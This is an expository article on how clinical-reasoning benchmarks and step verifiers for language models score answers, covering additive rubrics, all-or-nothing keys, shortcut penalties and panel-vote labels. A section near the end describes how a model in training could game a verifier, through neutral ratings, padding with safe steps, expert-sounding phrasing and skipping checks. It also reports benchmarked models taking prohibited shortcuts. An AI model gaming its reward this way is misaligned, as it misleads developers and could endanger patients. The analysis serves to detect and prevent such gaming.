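Brodeur's team graded differentials with the Bond score, which runs from 0 to 5. A list earns 5 if it contains the exact diagnosis and 0 if nothing on it is close, as Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) explain in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the preprint of the *Science* paper. Neither the position of the right diagnosis nor the number of wrong ones affects the score.

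Rao's cases use "select all that apply" questions. The models answered in their own words, and a medical student matched each answer to the manual's options. An answer got full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one.

| Test | What earns full marks | Cost of a surplus item |
|---|---|---|
| Brodeur, published cases | The exact diagnosis anywhere in the list | None |
| Brodeur, emergency patients | A diagnosis that is exact or very close, among at most five | None within the limit |
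| Brodeur, management cases | Every point on the rubric | Usually none |
| Rao, differential | Every correct option and nothing else | The whole question |

If the breathless woman's scan shows a clot, a model that lists pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, heart attack and heart failure gets 5 out of 5 under the Bond score. If the answer key for a "select all" question lists pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, heart attack and collapsed lung, the same answer fails under Rao's rule, both for leaving out collapsed lung and for adding heart failure. Few doctors would think either result describes the list fairly.

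For the *MSD Manual* questions, it is also partly a matter of opinion which conditions belong on an early differential, and under a strict key any answer that departs from the key writers' opinion fails. Each answer had only one grader, so agreement between graders can't be measured. In the *Science* study, the two physicians who graded the emergency lists gave the same score 54% of the time before they settled their differences.

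Studies like these two often use different rules. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the protocol for another comparison of models and clinicians, notes that each such study relies on a rubric written specially for it.

### How 75% correct becomes 80% failed

Rao's results look quite different with partial credit. According to the health website Peter Attia MD, the models' accuracy on the differential was then around 75%. Both figures can be right, because an all-or-nothing rule compounds small errors. If a question has $k$ options and a model judges each one correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, its failure rate is

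$$1 - p^k$$

With six options, the model fails 82% of the time when $p = 0.75$ and 39% of the time when $p = 0.92$. These inputs are only illustrative, since the number of options varies and errors on the same question are related. But a model could handle three-quarters of the options correctly and still fail about four out of five questions.

Models are still weakest on the differential when the scoring rule changes. In Rao's regression on question-level accuracy, differential questions scored about 21 percentage points below final-diagnosis questions. The difference in failure rates is about twice as large. Some of the 21 points may also reflect the questions themselves, because test results are available for the final diagnosis but not for the differential.

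Rao and colleagues say the weakness arises because models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open. The failure rate can't establish this, because a model that names only one disease and a model that names 15 both fail. Counting missing and surplus options separately would show which fault is more common. Developers would need to know this because fixing one fault makes the other worse.

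#### The PrIME-LLM score

Rao and colleagues combine the results for the whole case into a score called PrIME-LLM. They plot a model's accuracy in five domains (differential, testing, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous questions) along five equally spaced spokes, join the points and measure the area of the resulting pentagon. The score is that area as a share of the area for a perfect model. If $a_1$ to $a_5$ are the accuracies in the order of the spokes, the score works out as

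$$\frac{a_1a_2 + a_2a_3 + a_3a_4 + a_4a_5 + a_5a_1}{5}$$

The best models, including Grok 4, scored 0.78, and the worst, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 0.64. The models' ordinary accuracy ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90. Rao and colleagues present the wider spread as an advantage, but most of the increase comes from multiplying accuracies together. A model with the same accuracy $a$ in every domain scores $a^2$, and squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

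The score is also meant to reward balance but doesn't always do so. A model with 80% in every domain gets 0.64. A model with 50% in two domains and 100% in the other three has the same average, but gets 0.65 if the two weak domains are adjacent on the plot and 0.60 if they are not. The order of the spokes has no medical meaning. Five separate accuracies would be more informative, especially for someone deciding which steps need more labels.

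### The objection to 89% against 34%

The management result in *Science* has the opposite problem. allenlimd objects that the scoring rewarded models for listing things, in an eLetter to the journal reprinted on Substack, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. One management question, about a patient who is losing weight without trying, offers 19 points across 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford food. Models lose no points for ordering unnecessary tests. A question about antibiotics in the same case gives no points for clinically wrong choices, but most of the rubric only adds up points for the items listed.

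The eLetter extends the argument to the published diagnostic cases, where the prompt set no limit on the length of the differential. On 101 of them, o1-preview put the right diagnosis first 66.3% of the time and in its top ten 81.2% of the time. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, the model proposed more than 30 tests in eight categories, including a bone marrow biopsy if other findings suggested leukaemia. Two physicians graded that plan "helpful", one level below full marks, on a scale that did not lower the grade for longer lists.

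Most of the physicians' scores came from older studies with other graders, so part of any gap between their scores and the models' could come from differences in how strictly the graders marked.

#### What the rubric's designers wrote

Goh, Gallo and colleagues wrote the management rubric for a trial with 92 physicians, reported in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). They acknowledge in the paper that the rubric gives credit for potentially correct answers and deducts nothing for wrong ones. In their preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), they say more bluntly that a higher score means a more comprehensive answer, that no particular score marks good care, and that physicians who used GPT-4 might have done better "merely through verbosity alone".

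In the published version, scores rose by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters of text. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than the others, and adjusting for length cut this difference to 3.7. Length therefore seems to account for a good part of GPT-4's benefit in that trial, though not all.

Goh and colleagues tried to limit the reward for exhaustive answers by setting a maximum score for each question. In their published example, a 72-year-old woman has brief episodes of an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery. The first question is worth four points: one for a drug to prevent clots, one for a thyroid test, and up to two for an ultrasound of the heart, a check of her blood salts or a search for other triggers. A high-scoring physician earned the last two points by listing the ultrasound and the blood salts. The physician also listed two blood tests for heart damage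 or strain, which could neither raise nor lower the score. That physician finished with 21 of the case's 23 points, while another who gave terse answers got 8.

### What survives the objection

Length alone probably can't explain a gap of about 50 points. At 0.3 points per 100 characters, o1-preview would have needed about 16,000 extra characters (around 2,500 words) per case. That rate comes from physicians' answers and may not hold for a model's. But GPT-4 scored only 42% on the same additive rubric, so being a language model was not enough to score highly. Either o1-preview gave much better advice than GPT-4 or it was much more exhaustive, and the scores don't show which.

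The physicians also had only an hour for up to five cases, and they spent about 11 and a half minutes on each without GPT-4. An expert who uses that time to type the three actions that matter may know a dozen others that would have earned points. The 34% is best read as the share of a comprehensive list that doctors wrote down in limited time.

o1-preview's write-ups earned nearly perfect R-IDEA scores, but this result is similarly narrow. Brodeur's team prompted the model for roughly the elements that R-IDEA counts, and R-IDEA doesn't check accuracy. On the same cases, the model's first differential included a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly higher than the median for attendings or residents.

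Other results are less affected by list length. On the 101 published cases, o1-preview's first diagnosis was also right more often than the physicians', which a longer list can't explain. In another experiment, on six older cases whose text has never been public, the rubric allowed only three diagnoses and three next steps. The model's median score was 97%, against 74% for physicians with ordinary resources. The estimated difference was 20 points, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 41. Because that difference was not statistically significant, the eLetter counts this among the tests where the advantage is "small or absent", but six cases are too few to show that the advantage disappears when the number of answers is capped.

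#### The emergency patients

The emergency experiment is the strongest part of the *Science* paper. The model and the physicians worked from the same records, and the graders didn't know who had written which list. When asked to guess, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. Each list could contain at most five diagnoses. The 67.1% for o1 at triage counts the right diagnosis anywhere among the five, although the eLetter describes it as the share of patients for whom o1 ranked the right diagnosis first. Even with this limit, a doctor who wrote two diagnoses had fewer chances to be right than a model that wrote five, so also publishing how often each ranked the right diagnosis first would make the comparison fairer.

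At triage, o1 succeeded for 51 of the 76 patients and the two physicians for 42 and 38. On admission, the figures were 62, 60 and 53, so the model's lead over the better physician fell from nine patients to two. The eLetter concludes that AI's advantage is greatest when information is sparse. The numbers are consistent with this, but the gap could also have narrowed because the diagnosis had become easier for everyone.

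Even this result has limits. All the patients came from one hospital, and the comparison physicians were internists, not emergency specialists. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, since emergency doctors mostly decide who needs treatment first, what to do immediately and where the patient should go. A good differential helps doctors make those decisions but isn't enough on its own.

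The two studies' results conflict much less than their conclusions. By late 2024, a model could name the right disease at least as often as two physicians when a short list was enough. Newer models could still fail to reproduce a textbook's list exactly. Neither result shows how well a model chooses what to leave out.

Longer answers can be more complete without being padded. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan comparison, models wrote much more than clinicians and scored higher on completeness, yet graders found little irrelevant material in either group's answers. A rubric has to distinguish this kind of length from the length that comes from listing 30 tests.

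### Thirty items against five

An examiner might ask what to do next for the breathless woman and give one point for each of ten items: a CT scan of the lung arteries, kidney function, a blood count, a heart tracing, a troponin test for strain on the heart, her bleeding risk, any earlier clots, a chest X-ray, an ultrasound of the leg and continued oxygen monitoring.

A doctor writes five items on the examiner's list: the CT scan, kidney function (because the contrast dye can harm the kidneys), the heart tracing, the patient's bleeding risk and oxygen monitoring. A model writes 30 items. Nine are on the list, and the other 21, such as tests for rare infections and autoimmune diseases, are unnecessary.

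| Scoring rule | Five-item plan | Thirty-item list |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each useful item | 5 | 9 |
| The same, minus 0.25 for each unneeded item | 5 | 3.75 |
| The same as the first rule, but zero for more than six items | 5 | 0 |
| Only the first six items count | 5 | 1.8 on average, if the order is random |
| Full marks only for an exact match with the key | 0 | 0 |
| Full marks for any plan that includes the CT scan | 10 | 10 |

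The additive rule scores the long list far higher, a fault that helped to discredit patient management problems. The exact-match rule, which resembles Rao's, and the last rule, which resembles the Bond score, each give the two plans the same score.

The long list has four more useful items than the short one, but also 21 unneeded items. The short list therefore scores higher only if the penalty for each unneeded item exceeds $4/21$, or about 0.19 points. With a penalty of 0.1 points, the long list still scores higher, 6.9 to 5.

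Counting only the first six items is gentler than giving zero for exceeding the limit, and it rewards a model for putting important items first. If the model had opened with six useful items, it would have scored 6 and beaten the doctor, perhaps deservedly. Another option is to report both the share of useful items included and the share of the list that was useful. The doctor would score 50% and 100%, and the model 90% and 30%. A developer can then see the trade-off before deciding how to combine the two figures into one reward.

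### Setting the price of an extra item

For a model in training, the penalty also determines how sure it must be before it mentions something. Suppose that a useful item earns $w$ points, an unneeded one costs $c$, and the model thinks an item has probability $p$ of being useful. Adding it pays on average when

$$pw > (1-p)c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{w+c}$$

With no penalty, the model should list everything it can think of. If a useful item earns one point and an item that isn't useful loses 0.25, the model should list whatever has more than a 20% chance of being useful. Raising the penalty to one point raises that threshold to 50%.

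Scoring every item with the same credit and penalty would be dangerous. Doctors often want to keep a deadly condition in mind at a probability of 2%, and a threshold of 20% would train the model to drop it. A 2% possibility is worth mentioning only if the credit for a correct diagnosis is at least 49 times the penalty for a wrong one. A rubric needs to give extra weight to diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, or exempt them from the penalty. The penalty for an unnecessary test can depend on the test's price and risks, so that an unnecessary blood count is penalized much less than an unnecessary biopsy.

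Someone also has to decide which items are unnecessary. An item missing from the answer key may be a sound alternative that the writers didn't think of, and penalizing it would repeat the mistake of an overly strict key. It's safer to have experts sort the unlisted items from a trial run into useful, harmless and wasteful, and penalize only the wasteful ones. The rubric needs a rule for conditional advice too. If "consider a biopsy" is never penalized, a model will learn to write "consider" in front of everything, so the rubric should exempt a conditional item only when the answer states a specific and sensible condition.

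Step labels could similarly include a small penalty for each step that contributes nothing, which would remove the incentive to pad a chain with safe steps.

### Penalizing shortcuts

An additive rubric does not penalize surplus tests or conclusions that lack supporting evidence. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set out to penalize such conclusions in *CliniCARE-Bench*, which gives AI agents 750 questions about real hospital records, 30 for each of 25 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent must determine whether a patient's kidneys were injured in the 48 hours after a CT scan. For each question, the agent searches the record, consults the relevant guidelines and answers yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous".

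Clinicians wrote a rubric for each scenario, with four to nine required actions and three to eight prohibited shortcuts. A typical shortcut is to treat the time when a doctor ordered a procedure as the time when it happened. Each entry carries a weight of one or two points, and the process score is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{points for required actions taken} - \text{points for shortcuts taken}}{\text{points for all required actions}}\right)$$

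A system that earns eight of ten points but loses two for a prohibited shortcut scores 0.6. Extra searching can't raise the score once the system has done everything required. Chatrath and colleagues also report defect-free accuracy, which counts a correct verdict only if the system took no prohibited shortcut.

They tested 16 systems. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%, and defect-free accuracy was between 4.8 and 14.8 percentage points lower. Five of the systems show how unevenly the losses fell:

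| System | Accuracy | Defect-free accuracy | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% | 60.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.4% | 56.1% | 65.2% |

About one in five of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct verdicts involved a prohibited shortcut. The last two systems were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 mini made a median of 42 logged tool calls per case and Luna made 18. The system that appeared to search more had the worse process score, which is a good argument against rewarding effort. (The counts are rough, because some calls escape the log.)

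Language models did much of the grading, so small differences between systems deserve little weight. GPT-5.5 judged whether each system had met the rubric's criteria, and it was also the system that lost the least. Three models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the reference verdicts. Clinicians agreed with 64 of the 70 verdicts they reviewed, but they worked from the models' reports and did not search the records.

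Defect-free accuracy also has a gap, as one published case shows. A patient with liver disease was confused and had fluid in the abdomen. An infection of that fluid could have caused the confusion, but the record contained no test of the fluid, so the right answer was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite yes or no, and seven of those claimed there was no infection, which was a prohibited shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol pointed out the missing test but still answered "no".

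The three systems that answered correctly had taken no shortcut, so the case counts towards their defect-free accuracy. But they met none of the required criteria. One of them reported 95% confidence in its answer, and another reported 0%. If credit had also depended on checking whether anyone had tested the fluid, all 16 systems would have failed this case.

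## Training a step verifier on panel and rubric labels

A score that records only whether the verdict was right and no shortcut was taken can miss a lot, as in the liver case. Step labels will have similar gaps if a developer reduces each one to a single number too early. It is safer to store each judgment about a step separately, not only the votes, and combine them later.

### One record for each step

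A label record needs four main fields:

- **Key decision:** whether the step settles something critical to the case.
- **Panel votes:** how many doctors chose each rating, with their one-sentence reasons, since physicians' reasons helped every model in *ER-Reason*.
- **Rubric criteria:** which single-step criteria apply, such as the accuracy of a cited finding, and whether the step meets them.
- **Safety flag:** whether the step contains anything on the case's list of dangerous errors.

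For the breathless woman, the records would look like this:

| Step | Key decision | Votes, −2 to +2 | Rubric criteria met | Safety flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raises pulmonary embolism | No | None | Gives the risk factor, complaint and time course | No |
| 2. Lists alternatives | No | None | Findings against pneumonia are accurate | No |
| 3. Heart rate and oxygen | No | None | Findings are accurate and support the diagnosis | No |
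| 4. Swollen leg | Yes | 0, 1, 4, 8, 2 | Finding is accurate and supports the diagnosis | No |
| 5. Leading diagnosis | Yes | None | Diagnosis matches the key, and the points add up to 9 | No |
| 6. CT scan | Yes | None | Test fits the stated probability | No |

Only step 4 needs votes, because step 5 doesn't fit the panel format and the guideline determines step 6 once the chain includes a probability.

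Someone has to check every step for accuracy and safety, not only the key ones, to catch errors such as the false claim in step 2 that normal blood pressure rules out a heart attack. One more record covers the criteria that apply to the whole answer, such as an explicit ranking.

Each record also needs a version number. If someone changes a scoring rule after reading a model's outputs, Jiang and colleagues advise keeping the original ratings and rescoring every affected answer.

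### Training on the votes

Clinical step verifiers usually classify each step as right or wrong. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, trained a small model to read a question, some medical documents and a chain of reasoning, then output a plus or a minus after each step. The step's score is the probability the model assigns to a plus.

A verifier trained on panel votes should read the patient's details, the hypothesis and the new finding, then predict what share of doctors would choose each of the five ratings. Like the panel, it shouldn't see the sentence it is checking in the reasoning chain. If that sentence says the hypothesis is "more likely still", a separate program can translate this into +1 and look up the verifier's prediction for that rating.

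The standard training loss is cross-entropy. If $p_j$ is the share of doctors who chose rating $j$ and $q_j$ is the verifier's probability for it, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_j p_j \log q_j$$

This is the logarithmic score averaged over the panel, so it is lowest when the verifier's probabilities match the votes. Each training update changes the verifier's raw score for a rating in proportion to $p_j - q_j$. Once the verifier gives +1 a probability of 0.53 for the swollen leg, the votes no longer change its raw score for that rating.

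Now suppose the developer collapses the 15 votes into one verdict of +1. The target probability for +1 becomes 1, so a verifier that predicts 0.53 is still 0.47 too low, and training pushes it towards certainty. The leg step also gets the same label as a step on which all 15 doctors answered +1.

A verifier trained on many similar questions might still learn to give +1 a probability below 100%, because +1 wouldn't win every panel's vote. But it would be learning how often +1 wins, which with these shares is in more than 80% of panels of 15, though only 53% of doctors choose it.

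Like the logarithmic score, cross-entropy is risky when a rating got no votes from a small panel, as with −2 for the leg. Adding half a vote to every rating before training fixes this and gives −2 a share of about 3%.

Cross-entropy also ignores the order of the scale. Suppose a doctor answers +1. One verifier gave +1 a probability of 0.40 and +2 a probability of 0.45, while another gave +1 the same 0.40 but put the 0.45 on −2. Both spread the rest evenly. Cross-entropy gives both a loss of 0.92, although the second verifier thought that the leg most likely counted strongly against a clot. The ranked probability score separates them. Without a constant that the verifier can't change, it is

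$$L_{\text{order}} = \sum_{k=-2}^{1}(Q_k-P_k)^2$$

Here $Q_k$ is the verifier's probability of a rating of $k$ or lower, and $P_k$ is the share of doctors who gave a rating of $k$ or lower. For this one doctor, the first verifier's loss is 0.24 and the second's is 0.76. Both loss functions are lowest when the verifier's probabilities match the panel's shares, so a developer can add them.

The rubric criteria and the safety flag are yes-or-no judgments, so binary cross-entropy works for both. Safety flags will be rare, though, so a verifier that never raises one could look accurate. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that if 5% of notes document a condition, a model that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but misses every case. Developers should give flagged steps extra weight in training and report the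 share of flagged steps that the verifier catches.

### Do soft labels train better models?

A well-known comparison in image recognition used CIFAR-10H, a dataset that Princeton researchers published in 2019 with about 50 human judgments on each of 10,000 small photographs. Classifiers trained on the spread of judgments did better on unfamiliar sets of photographs than classifiers trained on single labels, and were harder to fool with deliberately altered images. But people agree about most of those photographs, and 50 judgments measure a split much better than 15 do.

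In medicine, Yun and colleagues compared what they call soft and hard labels, but neither came from doctors' votes. Both came from Monte Carlo estimation: the soft label was the share of attempts that reached the right answer from a given step, and the hard label was 1 if any attempt did. The researchers then compared these labels, and those of a language model that judged each step directly, with experts' labels on 180 steps:

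| Label | Correlation with experts, easy questions | Correlation with experts, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, from repeated attempts | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Hard, from repeated attempts | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Language model with medical documents | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Soft labels had no clear advantage over hard ones, and both did badly on difficult questions, where a model can reason well for several steps and still miss the answer. The 180 steps came from six questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. The result is evidence against judging a medical step by its outcome, but not evidence for or against using panel votes.

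Elangovan and colleagues cite work in dermatology in which ignoring experts' disagreement when testing models made them look better than they were. To find out whether the disagreement also matters for training, a developer could train the same verifier twice, once on the votes and once on the winning answers, then see which version better predicts new doctors' votes on new cases.

### From step scores to a chain score

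Suppose a verifier gives the six steps scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.90. Step 4 gets 0.60 because doctors are split over the leg. The developer has to combine the six scores into a single score to choose between whole answers or to reward an answer.

Developers don't agree on how. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) multiplies the step scores, as Lightman's team did in mathematics. Yun and colleagues use the lowest step score, and so do Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, a collection of labelled medical reasoning. A textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), also describes taking the average. The last column below shows what happens if step 2 contains the false claim about blood pressure and its score falls to 0.10:

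| Rule | Original chain | False claim in step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Mean of all six steps | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Mean of key steps 4, 5 and 6 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Mean of steps 5 and 6 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Mean of steps 2 and 5, if those were the key steps | 0.925 | 0.525 |

The product and the minimum both catch the false claim, but they also penalize legitimate disagreement. The model could raise its product from 0.35 to 0.58 and its minimum from 0.60 to 0.80 by deleting step 4. Averaging over key steps softens the penalty for step 4, or removes it if the developer leaves that step out, but then an error elsewhere may not lower the score. The last two rows give the original chain the same score, but only one lowers the score for the error.

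The underlying problem is that 0.60 could be either the probability that the step is correct or the share of doctors who would say the same. Multiplying makes sense for a probability, but a step that 60% of doctors would give may still be sound.

A better rule would use the minimum for facts, because one false claim can harm a patient however good the other steps are. For contested judgments, the developer can set a pass mark. For example, a rating could pass if the verifier predicts that at least a fifth of doctors would choose it. On the leg question, +1 and 0 would pass, while +2 and −1 would fail. If step 4 counts as 1 because it passes, the mean of the three key steps is 0.95. A safety flag on any step would reduce the chain's score to zero.

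The pass mark is unreliable when the panel is small. If exactly 20% of all suitable doctors favour a rating, a panel of 15 will include fewer than three of them about 40% of the time. A verifier trained on many questions may smooth out some of this noise, but a reviewer should read the reasons behind ratings close to the pass mark.

*FaithMed* (2026) offers another way to reduce the penalty. It scores each step on the parts of a rubric that apply at that point, then compares that score with the scores of other steps written in a similar situation. If every chain that discusses the leg scores about 0.60 on it, none is penalized much. But the more popular answer would still score higher, and a chain that skipped the leg would not be included in the comparison.

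### Where existing clinical labels come from

Yun and colleagues labelled their whole dataset for less than 20 dollars, using a large language model as the judge. The model read the question, the correct answer and retrieved documents, then marked each step right or wrong. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that medical verifiers need grounding in authoritative clinical evidence. But showing the judge the correct answer carries the same risk of hindsight bias as showing it to a doctor.

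Zheng and colleagues built their labels by having language models insert errors into correct chains, for example by inventing a test result, deleting an allergy check or narrowing the list of diagnoses. In all, 86 physicians in China checked the results. The evaluation set has 113,910 steps, each labelled correct or erroneous, with 14 types of error.

A verifier trained on labels that physicians had reviewed caught 76.7% of the erroneous steps, compared with 70.1% for one trained on unreviewed labels. It also raised false alarms on 2.1% of the correct chains, compared with 5.6% for the other.

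On a sample of 1,000 cases, two physicians independently gave the same label to 84.7% of steps. Both saw the same proposed labels, which probably raised their agreement. When a physician corrected a label, Zheng's team kept the correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they dropped 1,600 cases that failed this test. Some of those physicians were surely wrong, but the procedure also tends to remove cases where competent people differ, which are the cases where a panel label is most useful. The public release includes the original annotations, so other researchers can study the disagreements.

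Two other benchmarks start from reference steps. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents MedThink-Bench, which has 500 difficult questions. Two physicians annotated each question, and a third settled disagreements. A model's score is the share of the experts' steps that its answer covers. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents MedR-Bench, for which GPT-4o extracted the reasoning from the discussion sections of 1,453 published case reports. Another language model checks each answer for steps that add nothing, false steps and missing reference steps. Both benchmarks allow different wording, but they compare each answer with only one expert line of reasoning.

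None of these verifiers and benchmarks uses a panel's vote distribution. McCoy's script concordance benchmark does, but it scores answers to single questions, not steps in a chain. Two teams come closer to the key features approach. Zheng and colleagues mark which steps are critical to a case, and use those marks to choose where to insert errors and to grade how severe the errors are. Zhou's physicians record the steps they consider necessary. Neither team trains a verifier specifically on the few decisions that are both critical and often wrong.

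The combined record is an untested proposal. There is evidence for some of its parts, such as physician review, but nobody seems to have shown that a verifier trained on panel votes and key features improves a model's clinical reasoning.

#### Inserted errors and natural ones

A comparison of the two trained verifiers suggests which chains a developer should label. Yun's and Zheng's teams each had the same small medical model, Meerkat-8B, answer exam questions 64 times, and let the verifier choose the answer whose worst step scored highest:

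| Verifier | Majority vote of 64 answers | Verifier's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 75.8% | 70.1% |

Zheng's verifier, which learned to detect inserted errors, caught 75.7% of them and accepted 95.2% of the correct steps around them. Yet its choices were worse than a simple vote in five of the six combinations of model and exam tested. On Zheng's benchmark, Yun's released verifier caught 83.8% of the erroneous steps but accepted only 39.9% of the correct ones.

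The two verifiers differ in several ways, including whether they read medical documents, so the cause is uncertain. A likely cause is that errors inserted on purpose don't look much like the errors models make by themselves. Panel questions should therefore come mostly from chains as models wrote them.

### How a model could exploit the verifier

A model in training will learn whatever behavior earns reward, including habits that no doctor would call good reasoning. Developers can look for the most likely of these habits in advance.

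**Neutral updates.** The pass mark again lets a model score well by always answering 0. That answer, "this finding changes little", passes whenever at least a fifth of doctors chose it, as 27% did on the leg question. To test for this, a developer can change every rating in a set of chains to 0 and score the chains. If the trained model scores only slightly higher, it has learned little about the evidence. The developer should also compare how often the model and the panel answer 0, and include plenty of questions on which 0 fails.

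Averaging over all steps rewards a model for padding its reasoning with safe ones. Six extra steps at 0.98 each would raise the mean of the running example chain from 0.85 to about 0.92. MedThink-Bench, like other additive rubrics, does not penalize extra steps. In one of its cases, the judge credited a line of reasoning that the model later rejected, so a model might earn points by mentioning every possibility and then dropping most of them.

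A fixed list of key decisions removes much of this incentive. Developers can also track the share of steps that add something new, which Qiu and colleagues call efficiency. In their tests of how models choose examinations, efficiency ranged from 86.5% for Qwen-QwQ to 98.6% for DeepSeek-R1. Current verifiers may not spot padding on their own, since the frontier models that Zheng and colleagues tested as judges did worst on chains with redundant steps.

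**Expert phrasing.** A model can learn to sound like a senior doctor. Zhou and colleagues had doctors score the reasoning of twelve models, and the models' average scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. When a language model judged the same answers without the experts' reference steps, the averages ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, and its scores barely correlated with the doctors'. With the reference steps, the correlation rose to between 0.68 and 0.87. Very small judge models scored too generously even with the reference steps.

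Moving a chain to another patient is a good way to test whether a verifier checks each step against the case. When Zheng and colleagues attached their chains to unrelated patients' questions, their verifier gave 96.7% of the steps the same label as before. The chains probably repeat enough of the original case to explain some of this agreement, but a verifier that checked each step against the patient should have changed many more labels. A verifier that predicts votes from the case and never reads the model's sentence is less likely to fail this way. Its weak point is the program that translates sentences into ratings. If a sentence is too vague to translate, such as "the leg deserves careful thought", the program should record a missing answer instead of guessing.

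Verifiers have trouble detecting omissions. After training, Zheng's verifier caught 97.5% of the steps with wrong numbers but only 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite and 68.8% of those with a missed safety check. A model could therefore raise its score by skipping checks that it might get wrong. The best defence is to list the key decisions in advance, as writers of key-feature problems do. Training on cases with missed safety checks also helps. It raised the share of these that the verifier caught by 20 points, while false alarms on correct chains rose by 1.6 points.

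Some steps don't need a learned verifier. *Beyond Outcome Verification* uses fixed rules to check each step when a model assesses the risk of bias in medical studies, where published criteria define the decisions. A model can't pass this kind of check through persuasive wording, so developers should use one wherever a rule exists, as one does for the Wells total.

To detect exploits that nobody predicted, the developer can have doctors rate some answers from before and after training, without telling them which are which. If the verifier's scores rise and the doctors' ratings don't, the model has learned to raise its scores without giving better answers.

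### What 1,000 steps cost

The estimate of 60 to 90 script concordance questions an hour gives a lower limit on panel time, because writing a reason for each rating adds time. The table uses two minutes for each rating and its reason, and pay of 150 dollars an hour. Both figures are guesses that a developer should replace after a pilot.

| For 1,000 steps | 15 doctors | 3 doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 15,000 | 3,000 |
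| Hours, ratings only | 167–250 | 33–50 |
| Hours, ratings and reasons | 500 | 100 |
| Dollars, ratings only | 25,000–37,500 | 5,000–7,500 |
| Dollars, ratings and reasons | 75,000 | 15,000 |

Preparing the questions could take even longer. At three key decisions per case, 1,000 steps require about 333 cases. If each case takes a team up to three hours to write, as key-feature cases can, writing them all would take up to 1,000 hours. Starting from reasoning chains that models have already written and having a model draft the questions should reduce this time a lot.

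Checking every step for accuracy and safety takes additional time. Zhou's experts needed about 62 hours to grade answers to 500 questions, or seven and a half minutes per question. Given the experts' reference steps, GPT-4o-mini did the same job in 52 minutes for 80 cents, so a model could grade first and doctors could check a sample.

A panel of three doctors costs a fifth as much as a panel of 15, but it's too small to show how far doctors disagree. If the 15 votes on the swollen leg are representative of all suitable doctors, a panel of three would produce a majority for +1 about 55% of the time, a majority for 0 about 18% of the time, and three different answers 21% of the time. In the extreme case of one opinion per item, Elangovan and colleagues point out that disagreement may exist but hasn't been measured.

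A developer can save money by asking three doctors about every step and the other 12 only when the first three differ. If 40% of steps go to the full panel, that takes 7,800 answers, or 39,000 dollars if the doctors also give reasons. But three doctors can agree by chance. If 80% of doctors would give the same rating, a panel of three will be unanimous about half the time, and the disagreement will go unrecorded. The developer can estimate how often this happens by sending a random sample of the unanimous steps to the full panel.

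A thousand steps is also a small training set, since Zheng's verifier was trained on more than 100,000. It would be sensible to train the verifier first on cheap labels from a language model, then use the panel's votes to correct it on contested steps, where the model's labels are least trustworthy.

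## Checking that the labels measure reasoning

Even expensive labels can measure the wrong thing. A panel may give higher scores to answers that follow one hospital's habits, or a rubric may give credit for fluent writing, and a verifier trained on those labels will learn to favor these features as readily as it learns to favor sound medicine. Medical educators guard against this with a validity argument, the chain of evidence that a score means what its users take it to mean.

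### State the claim first

McNamara and colleagues built their cerebral palsy examination around a version of this argument from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. In Kane's version, a test's developers first state how they will use the scores, then list every assumption between a raw answer and that use, with the evidence for each one and the findings that would refute it. Kane groups the assumptions into four inferences: from an answer to a score, from these cases to similar ones, from the test to real practice, and from practice to decisions about people. McNamara's team judged its pilot evidence adequate for the first inference and only partly adequate for the other three.

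Developers often confuse the claim that a model's written steps are clinically sound with the claim that the model reasons soundly. The first is enough if a doctor will read the steps and decide what to do. Trusting the model with cases nobody has labelled requires the second, which needs much more evidence because the labels apply to the text, not to the process that produced the answer.

### Five kinds of evidence

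In a 2011 review, Lubarsky and colleagues sorted the published evidence on SCTs under the five headings that medical educators commonly use. Each heading suggests a check on step labels:

| Evidence | Question about an SCT | Check on step labels |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Are the cases realistic and uncertain? | Ask outside doctors which decisions matter in each case, then compare their lists with the labelled steps |
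| Response process | Do people choose their answers for sound reasons? | Read the reasons behind a sample of votes |
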